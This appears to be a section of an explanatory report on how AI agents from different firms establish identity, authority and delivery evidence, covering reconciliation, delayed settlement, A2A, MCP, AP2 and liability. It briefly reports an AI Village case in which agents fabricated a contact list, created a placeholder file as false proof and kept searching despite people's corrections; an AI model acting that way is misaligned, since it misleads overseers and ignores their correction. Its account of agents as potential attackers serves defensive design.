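Reconciliation means comparing a record with the system where the fact was first recorded, such as the bank's account for money or the dock's count for crates. The buyer's agent could match each ledger entry against the purchase order and the dock's receipt before paying. For order 117, the ledger lists forty crates but the dock's receipt shows four, so the agent would hold the payment and ask someone to look. The fixed-sequence trading agent in *TradeTrap* had no such step.

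The check has to compare the ledger with the primary system itself, because a copy of the ledger would contain the same mistake. The primary system can also be wrong. If the dock's count comes from the same badly configured scanner as the seller's, the two counts will match even though both are wrong. Someone therefore has to open a few deliveries at random and count the contents.

Honest records often disagree temporarily, for example when a lorry arrives after the dock has sent its daily count. If the buyer receives 1,000 deliveries a day and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, staff get ten false alarms a day. If there is one real problem a month, that is about 300 false alarms for each real problem, and staff may soon start approving flagged payments without looking. Allowing a day for late records and ignoring differences of one crate would remove many alarms, but it would also let small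 false claims through.

### Paying later

Delayed settlement limits the damage when every earlier check has failed. For example, the buyer can cancel a payment on the second day of a three-day wait.

UMA, an oracle that the prediction market Polymarket uses, is designed entirely around such a delay. As Kota describes it, someone states the outcome of an event and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the system accepts the statement. If somebody objects, holders of UMA's token vote on the answer over 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose money. People dispute only about 1.5% of statements, so most questions avoid the slow and expensive vote.

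The low dispute rate could mean that nearly all the statements are true, or that few people check the obscure ones. Like a cooldown on new software packages, the waiting period helps only if someone checks in the meantime. The vote is also a weak check, since token holders may know no more about the event than the person who made the statement.

Waiting two hours is reasonable for an election result but not for a lender whose collateral is collapsing. Delays can also stop a lender from defending itself. According to crypto.news' *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco*, Blizz told its users that its own timelock, a built-in delay on changes to the protocol, kept it from pausing before attackers had emptied it. Timelocks are still useful because they give users time to leave before a harmful change takes effect. A better arrangement is to let an operator stop new loans at once but delay all rule changes and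 large withdrawals.

The buyer could apply the same idea to order 117 by paying for small deliveries immediately and holding larger payments until the dock has counted the crates. An honest seller would wait longer for the money and might charge more because of the delay. If payments were reversible instead, the seller wouldn't have to wait, but a dishonest buyer could take the crates and claim the money back.

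## How do agents from different organisations settle who may write what?

Within one company, an administrator can give each agent its own account, limit what the account may change, and close it if something goes wrong. When a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, neither firm has that control over the other's agent or can inspect how it works. The buyer can't decide who may write to the seller's records, though it can delay its own payments.

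### Three tiers of common governance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by the rules that the interacting agents share. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department, but it is not government policy.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Main controls available |
|---|---|---|
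| Singular governance | One organisation, which runs every agent | Separate accounts, narrow permissions, full logs, shutdown |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, through a contract or a platform's terms | Shared definitions, shared identity system, signed records, dispute rules, cooling-off periods |
| Open environments | Nobody | Distrust by default, narrow tasks, limits on exposure, voluntary identity standards |

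Most of the technology for controlling permissions within one organisation already exists, though operators don't always use it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents work in a shared digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, would have helped the agents tell it apart from a real list.

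Firms under federated governance also have to agree on what their records mean. In one of the report's invented examples, a buyer's agent sends a supplier a coffee order with the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents used the agreed format correctly, so a signature on the order would not reveal the misunderstanding.

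In another example, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The buyer could reverse the decision if the deal were within one company, but another firm has accepted it, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents check their authority again before committing, and that deals become final only after a cooling-off period.

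One recommendation for open environments is to treat every unfamiliar agent as a possible attacker. Technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but no issuer of credentials for agents is widely trusted. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Nobody yet has the funding or standing to do the same for agents. Cancelling a credential is also difficult if its issuer has no contact with everyone who might check it. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but this works poorly for agents that run for months.

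Reputation scores don't settle who may write what, because one operator can register many agents that vouch for each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

### What one purchase has to establish

Suppose the buyer's purchasing agent finds the seller online and places order 117, for forty crates. Three protocols cover different parts of this purchase. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents find and message each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data, such as the seller's stock system. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, covers an agent's authority to buy and pay.

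| What the firms need to know | How the protocols check it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the seller's agent? | Signature on its A2A description | Optional |
| May the buyer's agent use the stock system? | MCP access token | Optional, with strict rules where a server uses it |
| May the buyer's agent make this purchase? | AP2 mandates | Required |
| What terms did the seller offer? | AP2 checkout, signed by the seller | Required |
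| Do both firms mean the same thing by "crate"? | No check | Absent |
| Did the payment go through? | AP2 payment receipt | Required |
| Did forty crates arrive? | No check | Absent |

"Required" here applies only to firms that have adopted the protocol, and none of them has to.

### Identity in Agent2Agent

With A2A, the seller publishes an agent card, a file describing its agent, at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include a name, a description, a version, the agent's skills and the addresses where other agents can reach it. Signatures and details of how callers should prove their identity are optional.

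*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that clients should verify a card's signature if there is one, but must decide for themselves which signers to accept and what to do when someone revokes a key. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, the client first puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't change the digest, and then fetches the public key from an address supplied with the signature.

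An impostor could sign a card with its own key and link to that key, so a valid signature means little until the buyer has decided whose keys to trust. Even the right seller's signature proves only that the seller published the description. The agent may lack the skills the card lists, and it may report deliveries falsely.

Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* attributes A2A's main security risks to how people implement and use it, including poor authentication and inadequate credential checks. The firm credits a Google team with helping to coordinate the analysis, so this is probably close to the designers' own view. That view is partly fair, because a careful operator can require signatures and keep a list of trusted signers. But some operators will skip these checks when a protocol makes them optional, so its designers are partly responsible for weak implementations.

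### Permission in the Model Context Protocol

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) access token lets an agent use a particular server. If a buyer's agent contacts a seller's stock system without one, the system rejects the request and directs the agent to an authorization server, which issues tokens. A person approves the access if necessary, and the agent then includes the token with every request. The token's scopes list what the agent may do, such as read files but not change them.

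Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. If a server uses it over the web, the agent's software must name that server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another service and must not pass it on. The stock system must therefore reject a token that the buyer's agent obtained for its own firm's email. These rules reduce the risk that the system becomes a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler did.

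The rules for checking the authorization server's own identity are less complete. The agent's software must record which authorization server it expects to hear from, and reject a reply that names a different one. Authorization servers should include their name in the reply, but they don't have to, and the software accepts a reply without a name if the server hasn't said it would include one. According to the specification, a future version is expected to make the name compulsory.

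WorkOS (2026) says that many systems still omit two older requirements: a client must name the intended server when it requests a token, and a server must check that each token it receives was meant for it. WorkOS gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells login software. If it is right, many systems that claim to follow the specification lack its main protection against misdirected tokens.

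The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol also changed how a server keeps track of a task. Earlier versions had sessions, which let a server remember a series of requests. Each request is now independent, and a server that needs to remember something gives the model a handle, a label that the model sends back with its next request. The release announcement says this is more reliable and easier to run on many computers. It also reports that handles worked better than hidden sessions because the model could see them and pass them from one tool to another.

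Akamai, a network and security company, reviewed the changes before their release. It said they removed several old risks, including session hijacking within the protocol, but warned that poorly secured handles and other application data could expose customers' information. The seller's software now has to check that a handle belongs to the customer who presents it. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the new version as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and operators. This criticism is compatible with the designers' case, since a simpler protocol can be more reliable and still leave more for each developer to get right.

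A token can limit who writes to the shared ledger, but it doesn't check whether an entry is true.

### Authority and terms in the Agent Payments Protocol

AP2 treats an AI agent as a potential attacker, even when it works for the buyer. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires ordinary code, not a language model, to carry out every check. If a person is present to approve order 117, the purchase works roughly like this:

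1. The seller signs a checkout, which states the goods and the price.
2. The buyer's agent prepares two mandates, or statements of authority. The checkout mandate covers buying these goods, and the payment mandate covers paying for them. Both are tied to the digest of the signed checkout.
3. The person reads and signs them on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls.
4. The buyer's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
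5. The seller checks the checkout mandate against the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase.
6. The seller and the processor return receipts that record whether they accepted or refused.

If someone changes the price after the seller has signed, the digests no longer match and the purchase fails. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, also requires the checkout mandate to contain the entire checkout and the seller's signature, so the signature on the mandate covers the seller's signed terms.

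AP2 also lets an agent buy when the user is not present. The user signs open mandates in advance that specify constraints, such as a maximum price, and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The seller and the credential provider each check that the purchase meets the constraints relevant to them.

The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In the server-hardware example, a mandate signed for the whole negotiation would still have allowed $20,000, but a one-day mandate would have forced the agent to ask for a new one, which could have set the lower limit.

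A shopping agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This stops it from approving several purchases with authority for only one. However, AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so other parties may also need to watch for repeated use.

A valid mandate shows that a person, or an agent with that person's permission, approved the purchase, but not what kind of agent is acting or who built it. Eco, a stablecoin company, notes that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol covers this separately by signing the agent's identity into its web requests. AP2 also does not specify how one shopping agent might delegate a purchase to another.

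### Evidence that the crates arrived

AP2's receipts cover a transaction only up to the payment. If the buyer pays in advance, the receipts prove that it paid for forty crates and make the terms hard for either firm to deny, but they contain no evidence of what was later delivered. If the buyer's payment agent instead waits for an entry in the delivery ledger before paying, it depends on that entry being true.

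In one commercial approach, each firm keeps its own signed history. *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) describes open-source software that records what a buyer requested and paid, and what a provider accepted and reported delivering. Comparing the two histories can reveal conflicts or gaps without a central database.

The comparison can expose a disagreement but can't settle it. Action State's chief executive, Steven Mih, acknowledges that preserving a record does not make it accurate or complete. The company's verification service checks the cryptography and structure of the evidence but does not certify that the claimed outcome occurred. A separate tool applies agreed rules to the records and can report that a requirement was met, missed or could not be evaluated. A report that a requirement could not be evaluated gives a payment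 agent a reason to stop and ask a person.

Reid and colleagues recommend similar signed records for federated systems, along with a shared identity system. They also caution that a signature does not guarantee that a record is accurate. The buyer still needs its own staff, or an inspector both firms accept, to count the crates.

### How many firms use these protocols?

MCP is widely used. Its July release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated builds can download the same kit repeatedly, so these numbers don't show how many firms use MCP or how many switch on its optional authorization. Better evidence of real use comes from the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, which says in the announcement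 that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

Purchases in which agents act for both buyer and seller still seem uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected several agents, even within one organisation. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people represent the suppliers. Card companies have begun to support agents that buy from ordinary shops. In January 2026, Mastercard launched such a service in Australia that lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made the purchase.

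Agents may also be writing more of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship on 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. A buyer's agent may therefore rely on a price-comparison tool that no person has reviewed, though AI authorship doesn't itself make a tool unsafe.

### Standards still in progress

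NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so the initiative could help firms agree on formats and tests but could not by itself make them take part.

In the same month, IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) proposed a new kind of agent card for A2A. The card would let an agent prove its identity cryptographically while showing each reader only some of the card's details. For example, a seller could prove that it is a registered business without listing all of its agent's functions. The proposal is still a draft.

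If the buyer's and seller's agents come from vendors with incompatible identity systems, neither can readily verify the other's credentials. Reid and colleagues call this problem standards fragmentation, and a common format would help with it. But the firms would still need an issuer they both trust and someone to cancel stolen credentials. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise this, and say that none has taken it on.

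### Who bears the loss?

The protocols produce evidence for a dispute but do not decide who pays. AP2's specification explicitly excludes how to resolve disputes and how long to keep the records. Reid and colleagues treat liability as a matter for the firms' contract, which can also name an arbitrator and specify whose reading of a disputed term prevails. Because an agent can't be punished or made to pay, Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for each agent.

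In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two automated agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A buyer therefore can't escape a purchase merely because its agent acted alone. The Act also covers cases where two firms agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. That firm can avoid the effect of an erroneous record if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure.

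For example, the buyer and seller might agree that the seller will check each ledger entry against its packing list and the buyer will check it against the order. If the seller skips its check and mistakenly records forty crates instead of four, a buyer that did its own check has a good argument for rejecting the entry. If the buyer also skipped its check, it can't use that argument, though it may have other claims.

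Courts have also held companies responsible for what their automated systems tell customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This was a small consumer case, whereas two businesses in a dispute would look first to their contract.

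Responsibility for misuse is harder to assign when the credentials were stolen. A contract could make each firm responsible for every entry signed with its key. If someone stole a seller's key and used it to sign a false delivery entry, the seller would bear the loss, which is reasonable because the seller is best placed to protect the key. A small seller might still refuse the clause or charge more to cover the risk.

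Stopping an incident can also create liability. If the operator of a shared marketplace halts all trading because false records are spreading, honest firms may lose business. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have when halting a system that many organisations use. A contract can authorise a halt in advance, but agents in open environments may have no contract with the operator or with each other.

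For order 117, the most useful clause would require the buyer to pay for the crates it counts at its dock, and would treat the ledger entry only as a notice of delivery. The buyer could then reclaim an overpayment without proving whether the seller lied, a thief used the seller's key or a scanner miscounted. The seller would need some protection against a dishonest count, such as the right to have an independent inspector recount the crates.
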